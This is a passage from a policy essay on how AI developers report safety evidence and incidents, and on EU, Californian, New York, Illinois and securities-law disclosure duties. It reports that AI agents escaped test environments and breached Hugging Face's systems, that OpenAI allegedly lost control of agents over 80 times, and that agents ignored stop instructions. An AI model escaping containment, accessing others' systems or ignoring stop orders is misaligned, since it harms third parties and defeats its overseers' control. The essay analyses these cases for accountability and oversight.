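Eleven days after acknowledging this, OpenAI set out a voluntary disclosure process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has no fixed timetable for complex cases. The most serious incidents may well be the complex ones. OpenAI published six cases with the framework, the earliest from October 2025, and warned that they were not a complete account or evidence of how often models misbehave.

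### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards, broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the office argued, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. No court has tested these allegations.

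The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An admission by the company would be strong evidence that the events occurred, but it is unclear what counts as losing control. Bonta's office has described the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". An agent that ignores an instruction to stop might be out of control without attacking anyone, so the two descriptions could cover very different events. The rate is also unknown because the total number of test runs isn't given. Eighty cases would be 0.8% of 10,000 runs, but less than one in a million if there were 100 million runs.

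The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these cases. Attorney General Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena before suing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. In the statements quoted by NPR and the Associated Press, he neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80. Anthropic's breaches support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they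 have no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own safeguards accurately.

### What an incident report needs

An incident report needs five things before readers can grade it as evidence. The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented, but the record is still incomplete.

| What the report should give | What readers can't judge without it | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the incident | Whether two counts cover the same kind of event | Unauthorised access to another company's systems |
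| The dates of the event and its discovery | How long the developer failed to notice | July 11 and July 19, with the link to Hugging Face established on July 20 |
| The number of runs or users exposed | The rate | Only "tens of thousands" of agents, with no count of similar tests |
| The detection method | How many other cases the developer may have missed | Hugging Face's own detection, then an OpenAI alert about unusual account activity |
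| Outside confirmation | Whether the developer's account is accurate | METR and Redwood on the agents' behaviour, but not on the safeguards or repairs |

On this record, the evidence that OpenAI's isolation failed deserves a high grade, but any estimate of how often it fails deserves a very low one. Corrections also need dates. Dubach argues that revising an account is a failure of reporting only if readers can't see what changed and when.

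Exposure counts would also make disclosure fairer to developers. Suppose one company monitors all of its million runs and reports 40 incidents, while another monitors 10,000 of its million runs and reports two. The first appears 20 times worse by raw count, but its observed rate is 40 per million runs, compared with 200 per million for the second. California's complaint draws partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, so a company that expects readers to compare raw counts has a reason to monitor less carefully or disclose less, unless the law requires it to report.

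## Disclosure and audit duties in law

By December 2026, the European Union and California required frontier developers to report safety evidence and serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws requires anyone to grade the evidence behind a safety claim.

| Law | What the developer discloses | Who receives it | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
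|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Risk assessments, test results, safeguards and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The AI Office and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk assessments and incidents | The public and state agencies | No required outside audit | $1 million per violation |
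| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework and incidents | The public and the state | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Safety framework, risk assessments, incidents and audit results | The public and state agencies | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | Separate amounts for first and later violations |

### The EU's model reports

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The Act doesn't specify those methods. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice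 to comply, and those that don't sign it must show compliance by other means.

The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a Model Report for each new model. The developer must send it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these companies, by the time the model goes on sale. The report must justify the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state what would invalidate that conclusion. It must also give all relevant test results, the scoring method, the elicitation used and, where possible, a comparison with human scores. The developer's framework must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

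These rules cover most of what Stein-Perlman found missing from company reports in 2025. The developer of Model X would now have to explain why it concludes from its biology scores that the model is safe, but the explanation would go to the AI Office. The developer would have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it could remove commercially sensitive details.

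The developer must also supply at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are enough to show what the test looks like but not to check its results. If 1% of the answers were dangerous, five random examples would include none of them about 95% of the time.

The Code comes closer to grading evidence than the American laws do. It requires evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Its suggestions include using large enough samples, checking statistical power and documenting how the test differs from real use. A reviewer using GRADE would ask similar questions but would then publish a rating. The Code doesn't require a rating, so a developer can make the same public claim whether the evaluation behind it was strong or barely adequate.

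### When outside evaluators aren't required

Developers that sign the Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model as well as testing it themselves. There are two exceptions.

The first applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

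The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must raise no materially different risks. This spares developers from paying for a full outside evaluation of every minor variant. However, the reference model may never have had an outside evaluation itself. It can be one released before the Code was published, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

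The exception might also allow gradual drift. Developers may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and a model that qualifies this way could apparently become the next reference after completing the rest of the assessment. If each of ten successive models were 1% more capable than the one before, the final model would be about 10% more capable than the first, even though each increase seemed minor.

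The Code's terms for outside evaluators are better than some that developers have offered. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, while SecureBio had four with GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Code doesn't state when a fee creates dependence, so it is unclear whether an evaluator like Faculty, which Anthropic pays for its work, meets this requirement.

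After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These rules give evaluators a firmer right to publish than those embedded at OpenAI obtained, but they cover models on the market, not ones that only staff use.

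### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a package of amendments in July delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not the power to fine model developers. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

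Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can test a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or if a company's information is insufficient. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. The Commission can therefore check a developer's claim without relying on an evaluator the developer chose.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets penalties for developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, refuse access or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum for a developer with $40 billion in yearly turnover would be $1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million, about 13 minutes of the same company's revenue, although the state could allege several violations.

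The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

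The law may not cover all of these cases. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* doubted that it applied to the breaches. If they are right, the Commission has the least power over a model before release, when its developer knows the least about it. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. When Hardwareluxx described the dispute in October, the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty.

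The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A five-day limit would have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare access, but not the weeks OpenAI took to discover it.

### California and New York

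SB 53 applies in full to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of any third-party involvement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A system card with this information meets the reporting requirement. The law doesn't require developers to involve a third party.

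*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This gives companies a common definition of the harm, which their own thresholds lack, but it does not specify how likely that harm can be before they must act, or what evidence they need.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as ZwillGen explains. They must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries stay confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information companies should give about internal models, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so regulators may find it hard to compare what different companies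 report.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to the California State Assembly. If the developer of Model X ran four trials, found large uplift in three and cited only the fourth, its claim to be below the threshold could well be unlawful. If it ran only a quiz and reasonably believed the result, the exemption would probably protect it. The ban therefore works better against concealment than against weak evidence.

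SB 53 could also discourage companies from speaking openly about risk. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies would find it safest to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. Companies can't do that in the reports the law requires, but they could say less in interviews and blog posts. The exemption for good-faith statements reduces this danger, though a cautious lawyer might still advise companies not to comment.

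New York has moved close to California's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law as sharing one template. According to the New York governor's December 2025 announcement, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements.

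New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. California also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. An escape that nearly caused a disaster might not count, although it could be strong evidence that a safeguard had failed.

### Illinois' annual audits

Akerman, a law firm, observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois tried to fill this gap with SB 315. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from self-reported compliance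 to verification.

The audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Until then, Illinois will rely mainly on what developers tell it. Developers must file reports with the state's emergency management agency, including regular summaries of risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law also sets rules for auditors' access to information and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

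An auditor under this law checks whether the company complied, which is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. Suppose the developer of Model X promises in its framework to run a fifty-question biology quiz before each release. If the auditor confirmed that the developer ran the quiz every time and scored it correctly, the developer would pass. The audit would be good evidence that the company kept its promise, but it would add no evidence about what novices could do with the model. A developer with an ambitious framework could fail an audit that a developer with a vague one would pass, so companies may promise less.

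In California's 2025–26 session, SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified companies would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have rewarded outside review, but it could also have weakened the incentive from liability if a certifier's standards were low. AB 1405, from the same session, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, limited their conflicts of interest and created a way to report misconduct. The session ended on November 30, 2026, so neither bill creates any duty unless it became law before then.

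### The White House accord and Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

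The accord applies to companies in every state and didn't require legislation. Illinois' law lets the state penalise a company that refuses an audit, whereas under the accord the company would risk only its reputation and its relationship with the administration. A company that falsely told customers or investors it was complying with the accord might still break laws against misleading statements. California's suit against OpenAI similarly relies on the state's general law on unfair competition.

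No federal statute imposed comparable duties when the companies signed. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

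### Disclosure to investors

Existing securities law offers another route to mandatory disclosure. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which require public companies in the United States to disclose "material" information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by considering both its probability and its size.

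Strauss and colleagues want AI disclosure duties modeled on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks. That rule requires a company to report a material attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how it manages such risks. The AI duties would cover events such as systematic model failures and major outages. Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 company filings that mentioned AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Companies may simply have had good news to report, but they also cite research that found the AI risk warnings in annual reports superficial.

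Liability for misleading investors could add something that SB 53 lacks. Most safety claims are opinions, such as "We believe that Model X is below our threshold." In *Omnicare*, a case that Strauss and colleagues cite, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a company's offering documents can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Model X's developer left out that its own biology team disagreed, or that it had never tested novices, investors might have a claim. That risk gives companies a reason to describe their evidence as well as their conclusions.

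These rules apply mainly to public companies. Strauss and colleagues wanted Congress to reverse 2012 changes that let large companies stay private for longer. Anthropic's IPO has since made it subject to the rules, but a private developer can still avoid filing regular reports.

The larger gap is harm to people who hold no shares. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and there is a 1% yearly chance that its model helps someone cause $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year. If courts would trace only one such case in 100 back to the company, its own expected cost is $5 million a year, or 0.001% of its value. Investors could reasonably ignore a cost that small, but the public couldn't reasonably ignore the expected damage. The victims also couldn't sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud, because only people who bought or sold the company's securities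 can claim damages under it.

Strauss and colleagues prefer material effects to "abstract" measures of capability because courts and investors already understand material effects. Their approach works for outages and faulty products, which happen often enough to show up in a company's results. A report filed four days after a rare catastrophe would be too late, and a capability test might be the only earlier warning.

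### How much evidence should come before regulation?

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He objected that the bill was not informed by an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. In 2025 Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting the standard of proof too high can lead a government to neglect real risks.

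Casper and colleagues argue that the first AI rules should make companies produce and share information. Developers run the tests and keep the records, and without a legal duty they can decide what to measure and what to share. A government that waits for strong evidence may therefore see little of it, and then treat the shortage as a reason not to act. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. The Commission's experience in 2026 supports part of this argument, since it learned of some incidents from newspapers even with reporting duties in force.

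Governments are also poorly prepared to collect such evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The opposing concern is that rules based on weak evidence can be expensive and misdirected. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is an example. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many far from the frontier. Each would need assessments and reports that did little for safety, and the specialists who wrote them would have less time for the most dangerous models. Because a fixed rule can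 also outlast the evidence for it, the chairs asked for a review about every two years.

The two positions conflict less if rules that cost less can be justified by weaker evidence. Suppose a restriction on a type of model would cost $5 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm if the danger is real. It is worth imposing only if the chance of danger is above 25%. Suppose also that a reporting duty would cost $20 million and reveal a real danger half the time, without false alarms, so that the government could then impose the restriction. Each discovery would save $15 billion after the cost of the restriction, so the reporting duty is worth imposing if the chance of danger is above about 0.3%.

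This calculation supports requirements to report incidents, disclose tests and admit auditors, but not every requirement a legislature might call transparency. The calculation also depends on the reports being informative. If developers file vague documents, or regulators lack the staff to read them, the chance of discovering a danger could fall from one-half to almost zero while the cost stays the same. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and its recruitment and pay for technical staff to be more like the UK AI Security Institute's.
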